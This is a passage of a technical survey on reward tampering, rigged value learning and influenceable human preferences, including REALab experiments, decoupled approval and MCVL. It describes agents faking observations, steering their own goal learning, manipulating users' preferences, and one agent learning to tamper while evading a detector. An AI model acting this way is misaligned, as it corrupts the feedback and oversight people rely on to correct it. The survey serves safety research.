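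On the grid, this agent expects to gather two rocks whichever way it goes, so it takes the direct route, passes the user and ends up gathering the diamond. This good result depends on the layout, because if the shortest route crossed the value tiles, the agent would walk over them regardless of how they would change its goal.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent people from changing its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has reasons to preserve people's ability to change its objective and to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse. The TI-ignoring agent is only weakly corrigible. Like Armstrong's indifferent agent, it won't maintain the channel through which people correct it. It would also start an unstoppable process for making diamonds, even if its user was about to decide against diamonds. Designers could penalise such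 actions in the current reward function, but they would have to foresee those actions.

These conclusions require the reward function to affect only the agent's choices. This assumption fails if others can see the function, because the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world without scoring its own future contents. For a TI-considering agent, the function also cannot give any information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction.

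The learning algorithm may determine which variant designers get. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore time-inconsistency, because it estimates an action's value by assuming the best available actions will follow. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for it.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter compared an ordinary learner with one that optimised the current reward function in the *Baba Is You* version. The initial rules rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds. The ordinary agent soon learned to change the rules and collected more reward. The other agent left the rules alone and collected more diamonds. It had learned separate value functions for rocks and diamonds, and used the one that matched the current rules. This was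 easy to do with only two possible goals. Everitt and colleagues expect that most algorithms that plan with a model will be relatively easy to adapt to optimise the current reward function, but that other algorithms may be harder.

### Learning the reward function without a reason to influence it

An agent that optimises only its current reward function does not plan to learn a better one. Uninfluenceable learning, which Armstrong and colleagues defined formally in 2020, lets an agent plan for future evidence without giving the agent a reason to influence that evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs.

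In direct learning, the reward depends on the intended reward function, $\Theta^R_*$, which the agent can't observe or change. The user provides data $D_t$ about it. The data can affect the reward only through the agent's later choices, as in

$$A_1\to D_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3.$$

The agent therefore has a reason to make the data more informative, but not to bias it towards an easier goal. The integrated Bayesian agent and the robot in an assistance game both use this design.

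The 2019 version of the paper shows the difference with a grid. The user is equally likely to value or dislike each type of object. The agent can ask an expert, who reports the correct values, or a fool, who always reports 1 for both types. Suppose again that there are one diamond and two rocks, and that reaching either adviser takes no time.

| Adviser | Expected reward if the agent believes every report | Expected value to the user |
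|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fool | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the reward its reports will produce asks the fool. A direct learner that understands both advisers asks the expert, because it knows the fool's answer contains no information.

The drawback, as in an assistance game, is that designers have to supply an accurate model of how people's feedback depends on what they want. The agent can't learn this model from experience alone because it never observes $\Theta^R_*$. If the designers mistakenly give the expert and the fool equal credibility, the agent may ask both and average their answers. It may then become confident in the wrong goal and lose its reason to accept correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore the effect of future corrections to the model, just as a TI-ignoring agent ignores future changes to its reward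 function. It would then have no reason to resist the corrections.

The other design, called a counterfactual reward function, uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. The diagram contains two copies of the world. The agent's chosen actions produce the actual states, while the reward function that scores those states comes from the imagined copy, where the safe policy acts. The agent's actual actions therefore have no path to this function.

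On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user updates its reward function, it can predict that this policy would lead to a function that rewards diamonds. It then gathers diamonds, regardless of its actual reward function. This approach is a version of an idea in Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 work on indifference.

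Designers don't have to specify how every kind of corrupted data relates to the intended goal, but they need a safe policy. The agent must also learn how people's feedback would change under that policy, which it can do if the same causes operate in the actual and imagined worlds. Both designs may require a lot of computation. For systems that answer questions, Armstrong suggested a method that requires less computation, in which chance decides whether a person reads the answer. Designers can then score the system on cases in which nobody read its answer, so the answer could not have influenced the result.

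Both designs leave in place the causal path through better information. This path is usually useful, but an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn their preferences, which is represented the same way in the diagrams as asking politely.

### Basing reward on beliefs or history

The designs so far protect the reward function or the evidence that shapes it, but the function may still receive false observations. In another version of the grid, the agent and its reward function receive a view of only the agent's square and the eight around it. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to this view, and the fake then moves with the agent. If the agent covers all nine squares with fake diamonds and goes to the goal area, it gets the maximum reward without bringing any real diamonds there. The fakes also block the agent's own view, so it would benefit from memorising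 the route first.

Optimising the current reward function does not remove the agent's incentive to falsify its observations, because the function is correct and only its input is false. In principle, the agent could also judge future states using its current observation function, as it was before any tampering. Designers would then have to describe accurately how every state produces an observation, which Everitt and colleagues consider much harder than giving the agent access to a reward program on a nearby computer.

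Belief-based reward does not need this description because it scores the agent's beliefs about the state. Everitt and colleagues called such rewards model-based in 2019 and credited Hibbard with the idea. In the diagram, an arrow from $S_2$ to $R_2$ replaces the one from $O_2$ to $R_2$. The agent now values observations only because they help it choose later actions. An agent that knows its diamonds are fake expects no reward from them and has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

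Designers still have to find the relevant objects in the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard's agent had to find John Smith. The agent may not represent real and fake diamonds separately, and its representation may change as it learns. People could train a reward model on these internal representations and update it as they change, but the training data would need protection from tampering.

A designer can also base reward on the whole history of actions and observations, as Dewey did. This leaves the path $A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$ in place but adds an arrow from $A_1$ directly to $R_2$, which lets the reward function discount observations the agent has faked. The diagram can't show whether the function does this correctly, so the diagram doesn't rule out input tampering.

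Everitt and colleagues argue that belief-based reward gives the agent no reason to alter its own beliefs, because the agent judges its plans by its present beliefs about future states. Dewey made much the same argument about falsified memories. Everitt and colleagues represent the agent's memory as a separate node whose only path to a later reward is through the agent's next action, so the agent has a reason to keep its memory accurate.

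### What a diagram leaves out

A diagram can show that an agent has no incentive to cause an effect, but not that the effect won't occur. The redesigned recommender has no incentive to change opinions, but it will still polarise users if the posts with the most predicted clicks are polarising. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive, even if every optimal policy produces them.

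The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. The path to reward-function tampering looks the same whether tampering would add 0.01 to the agent's reward or triple it. Designers need numbers to predict whether the agent would abandon its intended task to tamper. They also need to know the causal structure, because if they overlook a connection between the reward program and another machine, the diagram may omit a path that a capable agent will find.

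Even a correct diagram of the world may not match what the agent believes. A TI-ignoring agent is designed to plan with a false picture of its future behaviour, but other agents can be wrong by accident. A planner that uses a learned model of the world may find actions that score well only because the model is wrong. Everitt and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their argument about belief tampering, which treats the planner and model as one agent. They expect that such errors will usually make the agent ineffective rather than capable and dangerous. That is plausible when the model is wrong about basic physics, but less so when it predicts the world well and is wrong only about what its user wants.

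A causal diagram describes the objective that designers intend an agent to optimise. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed. Removing a path from the objective therefore doesn't prove that a trained system will pursue that objective.

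## 2020–2026: when an agent can influence what it learns to value

A causal diagram shows whether an agent's actions can affect the reward function it learns, but not which goal the agent would favour or what it would give up to learn that goal. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong and DeepMind researchers Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg used probabilities to study these questions for agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. They showed that such an agent may choose a plan that is worse than an available alternative under every goal it is considering. Later researchers asked whether there is a fixed goal to learn at all, since an agent can also change what people want.

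### A goal for every history

Suppose an agent takes $n$ actions, receives an observation after each one and then stops. A reward function $R$ gives one score to the whole history, and a learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ to each reward function after each complete history $h_n$. Like Dewey's value learner, the agent scores each history by the goals it would hold at the end. It predicts histories using a prior $\xi$ over environments. Any way of getting from a history to a goal counts as a learning process, including very bad ones. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, gives the example of an AI that writes its own instruction on the ground and then obeys it.

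In the paper's main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent for advice and treats the answer as final. The reward function $R_B$ rewards becoming a banker, and $R_D$ rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the child would score 10 under $R_B$ and 1 under $R_D$, whichever parent they ask. Each parent could recommend either career, so there are four possible worlds.

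### Riggable and influenceable processes

To test whether an agent can steer its learning, Armstrong and colleagues take the average of the reward functions it might adopt after a history:

$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R.$$

A process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the expected average

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable. This resembles Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, but it is slightly weaker because it applies to the average reward function and not to the probability of each one. An agent could move from equal belief in $R_B$ and $R_D$ to certainty about a third function halfway between them, and the process would still be unriggable.

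A process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns goals to environments $\mu$ so that

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | After asking the mother | After asking the father | Type of process |
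|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | $R_B$ or $R_D$, 50% each | $R_B$ or $R_D$, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | $R_B$ or $R_D$, 50% each | $R_B$ or $R_D$, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

When all four combinations are equally likely, no rule $\eta$ can produce the child's beliefs. In one of the four worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of $R_B$, so $R_B$ must be correct in every world that fits her answer, including this one. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so $R_D$ must also be correct in this world.

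Extra information can also make this process riggable. If an aunt tells the child what each parent would say, and the parents disagree, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The 2021 post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* compares this with a "ghost" scenario, in which the child would hear the same answer from either parent. Each answer is as likely as before, but the aunt's information no longer lets the child choose between careers.

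### Steering towards an easier goal

A child who knows that the parents disagree will ask the mother, because asking her leads to a score of 10 instead of 1. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a similar problem with a bot that is rewarded for admitting users who know the password to the secret part of a forum. If the bot can send messages to users, it can tell them the password and then ask for it. The password check still works perfectly, but a correct answer no longer shows that the user has a right to enter.

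Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. In another example from the 2020 paper, a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is easy. An agent with a 70% chance of winning would expect a reward of 0.7 without the swap and close to 1 with it.

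### A choice that is worse under every goal

Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but that asking the mother now costs 1 under both reward functions.

| Action | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Goal the child adopts | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

The child asks the mother, even though asking the father is better whichever goal is correct. The child compares 9 under one goal with 1 under another, and never compares the two actions under the same goal.

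A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more alarming example. An agent can either ask a person whether they want heroin or give it to them without asking. If it gives them the drug, it learns from their euphoria that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, they refuse, and it learns that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by both standards, but the agent gives them the heroin because doing so earns it 5, while asking would earn it 1. The commenter finds it strange that the agent knows in advance how each action will change its goal, but thinks the same problem would arise if the agent had only probabilistic beliefs about this.

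Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. In outline, suppose that every possible result of plan A beats every possible result of plan B under each candidate goal. For each goal, some benchmark score lies between the two sets of results, so plan A always scores above it and plan B below it. Since neither plan can change the average goal, the average benchmark is the same for both, so plan A has the higher value.

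They also prove that every riggable process has a relabelling under which the agent accepts a guaranteed loss. A relabelling changes the reward functions on offer but not how evidence selects among them. For example, it could subtract 1 from both functions when the child asks the mother. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that every riggable agent accepts such a loss under its actual reward functions. Without the subtraction, asking the mother is no worse than asking the father under either function.

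### How the two conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's expected final belief in a reward function is

$$\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\xi}\big[P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,\big|\,h_m\big]=\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,\big|\,h_m\big].$$

The right side is an average over environments, and $\pi$ doesn't appear in it. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which one it is.

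The converse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough. For any unriggable process, there is then an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, along with a prior that predicts the same observations. The full set of deterministic environments is always rich enough.

For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the four original worlds are sufficient, but the goals are peculiar. If both parents would say "banker", the correct reward function is $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$. If both would say "doctor", it is $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$. If they disagree, it is the average of $R_B$ and $R_D$. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers two worlds equally likely, and their average is

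$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D\right)=R_B,$$

as before. The new process is uninfluenceable, but only because it is about goals that neither parent has in mind.

This matters because the two processes lead to the same behaviour. Applied to the chess agent, the construction needs worlds in which the coin would land one way if the agent swapped its reward functions and the other way if it didn't. *Learning and manipulating learning* concedes that the theorem may require "impossible" environments. If the prior includes them, the process counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps its reward functions and loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable process therefore protects designers only if its environments are realistic and its rule $\eta$ describes something the designers care about.

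### Learning what would have happened

Any learning process has a counterpart, based on a default policy, that the agent can't influence. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose instructions are in an envelope. If it must follow what someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't affect its goal. If it must follow what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own instructions. If it must follow what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write a message, but it can't learn anything about its goal from that message.

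In general, designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define

$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho).$$

For each possible environment, the agent works out which goal the original process would have chosen if the agent had followed the default policy. Its real actions only provide evidence about the environment. The counterfactual reward function that Everitt and colleagues drew in a causal diagram works the same way. If the default is to ask the mother, the child's goal is whatever she would say, even if the child never asks.

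The paper tests this on a small grid. The agent starts one square from the father and two squares from the mother, with money on one adjacent square and a stethoscope on another. Taking the money is worth 10 under $R_B$, taking the stethoscope is worth 1 under $R_D$, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked either parent gives the two functions equal weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the paper also treats her answer as correct when scoring both agents. Both learn by trial and error, using Q-learning.

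| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its correct score | Counterfactual agent's correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
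| They agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent has already learned to expect "banker" from the mother, but it can't give $R_B$ full weight until she says it, so it asks her anyway and takes five steps when one would be enough. When both parents would say "doctor", it doesn't ask either of them, because without an answer it can count the money at half its value, while asking would leave it with a goal worth less than 1.

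The result for all four combinations depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent would score 5.2, while a counterfactual agent that still followed the mother would score 2.25. The case where both say "doctor" is stronger evidence for the repair, because the standard agent ignores advice that both parents would give.

### What the repair needs

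Predicting what would have happened under the default policy is easy on a grid where the mother's answer is fixed, but much harder when the agent's arrival has already changed the people it is learning from. Designers must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" so that the agent can recognise these things in the world.

Making the learning process unriggable also limits later correction. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle the details in advance. They suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

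They also describe an algebraic fix that adds a correction to the reward function after each action to keep its average the same. Suppose one action always leads to $R$, while another leads to $R$ or $R'$ depending on a coin toss. If the first action is the default, the correction changes the two possible results of the toss to $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$ and $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$. These average to $R$, so the process is unriggable. But half the time the agent then has a reason to work against $R'$, one of the goals its designers had considered.

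Even an uninfluenceable process may learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI that asks one of them at random what people want, and obeys the answer, has a proper learning process because it learns a fact about what that guard says, even if that guard is the liar. An AI that first works out which guard is truthful may not have a proper learning process, though its approach seems more sensible. If it commits to an answer only once it is certain, it can stop investigating just before that point, or force the truthful guard to give a convenient answer before then.

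A commenter on the post raises a more serious objection, which shows that protecting an agent's goal doesn't necessarily protect the people whose wishes it is supposed to serve. Suppose an agent's reward function measures how much its teacher smiles and can't be changed. The agent's learning process is trivially unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter suggests using causal models that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment.

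### When the person changes

In a comment on *uninfluenceable agents*, a reader imagines someone optimistic about value learning replying to these problems that the initial state should, of course, determine what the agent learns. An assistance game works this way because the person's preferences never change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If designers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health. She would then be truly satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

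Their model is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the usual state of the world $s_t$. The agent's action can change both:

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so two versions of the same person can judge the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

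For example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would value this at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values further exposure at 100, but he returns to his original state if the recommender stops. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0. Over three steps, constant exposure is worth $-100+100+100=100$ if each step is valued by Bob's judgement at the time, and −300 if every step is valued by his original judgement. Even if the designers knew Bob's preferences perfectly, they would still have to decide which total to use.

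The numbers alone don't determine which version of Bob should have authority, because they could equally describe a tutor who persuades a reluctant child to practise the piano until the child loves it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts about the influence that the formal model leaves out.

### Influence and how far ahead the agent plans

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the agent's policy $\pi$ with a policy of doing nothing. The agent influences the person if

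$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This is broader than the definition used with causal diagrams, because it includes side effects that don't help the agent.

They prove a theorem for simple cases in which one action can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. An agent that maximises reward as the person judges it at each moment will make the switch if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward available afterwards is high enough compared with the best average available without switching. Any initial loss of reward becomes negligible over a long period.

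A shorter planning horizon doesn't always help. A recommender that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, which increases engagement now but reduces the user's trust. One that plans further ahead may avoid it. A longer horizon can therefore make influence more or less attractive.

### Eight criteria for changing preferences

The paper compares eight objectives an AI could have when preferences change. Besides the example of Bob, it uses one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He hasn't pursued this ambition, and his AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

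| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores Bob's earlier objections entirely |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Entrenches old preferences, or leaves Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | That of the person as they would have been without the AI | Can still make Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
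| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One judgement that designers consider correct | Requires a contested moral choice, and can still change the person |
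| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Recommenders that learn from clicks use something like real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual training of language models on human feedback. People judge answers after reading them, so a model can earn more reward by flattering them or hiding information. Initial reward is current-utility evaluation applied to a person's preferences, and natural-shifts reward resembles the counterfactual repair with inaction as the default policy.

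The comparison also shows a limit of uninfluenceable learning. The assistant can't alter what Derek wants at the start, so learning it can be uninfluenceable. But the assistant still has a reason to change Derek, because his original ambition is to become someone who will regret it.

ParetoUD is the authors' attempt to permit beneficial influence without first deciding which influence is legitimate. It requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, which means that

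$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\ge\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that it can't improve according to one reward function without making it worse according to another. A therapy chatbot could use this objective if every possible version of its user agreed that the treatment was at least as good as none. But an objection from any one version rules out a policy, so the recommender must leave Bob alone even if he is already a conspiracy theorist who wants more conspiracy content.

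These failures come from small examples with invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The model also requires a meaningful definition of doing nothing, which may be hard to give for an assistant that someone consults every day. It also cannot directly represent people's preferences about how their own preferences should change, which might separate welcome influence from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which past or future self should decide.

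*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", partly defends myopic objectives. It combines a one-step horizon with a reward for approval that takes the longer term into account. A theorem in the paper shows that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive. It may therefore still gain by misleading whoever gives that approval.

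### Preferences that form during the interaction

Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the objection further in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that people often form preferences while acting, choosing and answering questions, rather than simply revealing preferences they already had. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. After a difficult choice, they often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their original preference was weak. A value learner that asks people about their preferences may therefore help create the preferences they report.

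People may still have some stable preferences despite this evidence. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identities and abstract values, and they describe values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent. An agent might avoid some manipulation by learning these values instead of momentary wants. But its designers would have to decide that values take priority when they conflict with wants, which is the kind of moral choice that privileged reward requires.

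Kanwal and Tran propose that designers regulate how AI systems affect the way people's preferences develop. Among other things, they want people to endorse the changes on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. They note that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately, so avoiding all influence isn't obviously ideal. Endorsement is a difficult test, however, because influence can produce it. Bob would approve of his conversion once he was a conspiracy theorist, so his approval afterwards can't be enough.

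Preferences also change across whole societies, through cultural drift, generational change and sudden changes in circumstances. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that personalised assistants that target a user's current preferences can miss these changes. It extends the problem from one person to a population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, social network structure and differences between people.

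## 2020–2026: tests on trained agents

The formal results describe ideal agents, so researchers also have to test trained ones. In 2020, a team at DeepMind built a simulated world in which trained agents could tamper with their feedback.

### A world without a reward channel

Most simulations send the reward to the agent through a channel that its actions can't affect. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) removed this channel in *REALab*, a three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks encodes the agent's reward. At each step the simulation places one of the blocks, and the agent reads the distance. The agent can also push, carry or throw either block. Moving the block that the simulation places makes only the next reading wrong, but moving the other one makes every later reading wrong, because the simulation still measures from where that block started.

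The blocks stand for anything that supplies feedback, including a person whose preferences an AI assistant could change. Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by comparing the number the simulation writes with the number the agent reads. The difference between the two doesn't show whether an agent moved a block to get a higher reading or knocked it by accident, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

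In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An ordinary reward maximiser went straight to the blocks, carried them away and ignored the apples.

### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy in this world. Their agent learns from approval, meaning that a supervisor rates an action with its long-term consequences in mind, so the agent only needs to maximise its next rating. In each state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Only the rating of $k$ changes the policy. The earlier theory of decoupled evidence used reports about other states, whereas this method uses ratings of other actions in the same state.

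Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but pushing adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. An agent that requests a rating for the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. A decoupled agent that pushes half the time receives an average of $1+5=6$ when it requests a rating for working and $0+5=5$ when it requests one for pushing, so working still rates higher by 1.

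The proof for policy-gradient learners, which directly adjust the probability of each action, follows the same reasoning. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true rating and $c_{s'}$ the amount that tampering adds in the next state. The average update is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

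The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is the change in the network's parameters that makes $k$ more likely. The last term separates into two factors because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor is always zero, so the tampering does not affect the average update.

This requires tampering to add the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for an action that raises only its own rating. If pushing added 10 only when the agent asked about pushing, the ratings for pushing would average $10p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent pushes. The agent would learn to push if $p$ started above 0.1 and to stop pushing if $p$ started below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work when such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to later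 work.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward maximiser with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent that receives the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

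The agent in the last row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is the rate of accidental tampering. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matches that rate, but most of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that maximises only its next rating has no reason to walk to a distant block, so it tampered only when the apples led it past one. Decoupling would matter more if a single action could do more, such as giving an instruction that another system carries out over many steps.

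These figures are averages over only two training runs, and the supervisor was a neural network already trained on the true reward. A human supervisor would make mistakes and might struggle to rate actions that the agent didn't take.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an ordinary tampering agent. The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering. This agent learned to turn between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

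Tampering depended on the learning algorithm as well as the feedback. Q-learning updates some actions more often than others, and the decoupled version corrects for this. Without the correction, the agent's tampering rate rose from 12% to 19%, even though the supervisor's ratings were the same.

### Forecasting what an experience would teach

Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can judge long-term consequences. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces MCVL, a practical form of current-utility evaluation. MCVL keeps the ordinary reward signal but controls which experiences the agent learns from.

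MCVL works with agents that store their experience and train on random samples of it. Each stored item, called a transition, records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. From these the agent learns a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the immediate reward, and a value function $Q_\theta$, which predicts the total future reward. When a new transition arrives, MCVL does the following:

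1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. It scores both with the reward model and value function that the agent holds now.
4. It stores the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

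The score for a run of $n$ steps is

$$R_\psi(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R_\psi(s_1,a_1)+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}R_\psi(s_{n-1},a_{n-1})+\gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

In the Box Moving task, an agent should move a box upwards by stepping on arrows. A cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5, and an agent that keeps returning to it also moves the box down. The copy that learns from this bonus starts returning to the cell repeatedly. The current reward model has not been trained on the bonus, so it gives this behaviour a low score, and MCVL discards the transition. When Opryshko and colleagues moved the bonus to a cell where collecting it didn't interfere with the task, MCVL accepted every transition and the agent learned the best policy.

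Like the realistic agent in the theory of self-modification, MCVL predicts how a change would affect the agent's later behaviour and evaluates the result by current standards. An ordinary learner still chooses the agent's actions, so the agent can tamper while exploring. MCVL is meant to stop it from learning to repeat the tampering.

### The 2-epsilon guarantee

Let $\tilde\pi^+$ be the policy trained with the new transition and $\tilde\pi^0$ the one trained without it. Write $J^*$ for a policy's true expected return and $\hat J$ for its score. Suppose $\hat J$ is within $\epsilon$ of $J^*$ for both policies. If MCVL accepts the transition, $\tilde\pi^+$ scored at least as well as $\tilde\pi^0$. The score of $\tilde\pi^+$ may be too high by $\epsilon$ and the score of $\tilde\pi^0$ too low by $\epsilon$, so the true returns satisfy

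$$J^*(\tilde\pi^+)\ge J^*(\tilde\pi^0)-2\epsilon.$$

MCVL therefore rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. By similar reasoning, it never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than $2\epsilon$.

For example, suppose $\epsilon=1$ and the honest policy has a true return of 7. A hacking policy with a true return of 4 can score at most 5, while the honest policy scores at least 6, so MCVL rejects the hack. If the hacking policy's true return were 5.5, it might score 6.5 and be accepted.

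The assumption is demanding because $\epsilon$ has to cover the hacking policy too. Designers need a scoring function that the hack doesn't fool, which is much of what they were trying to achieve. Small errors also add up over a run. If $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors in the reward model and value function, and the runs use the true dynamics of the environment, then

$$\epsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_Q.$$

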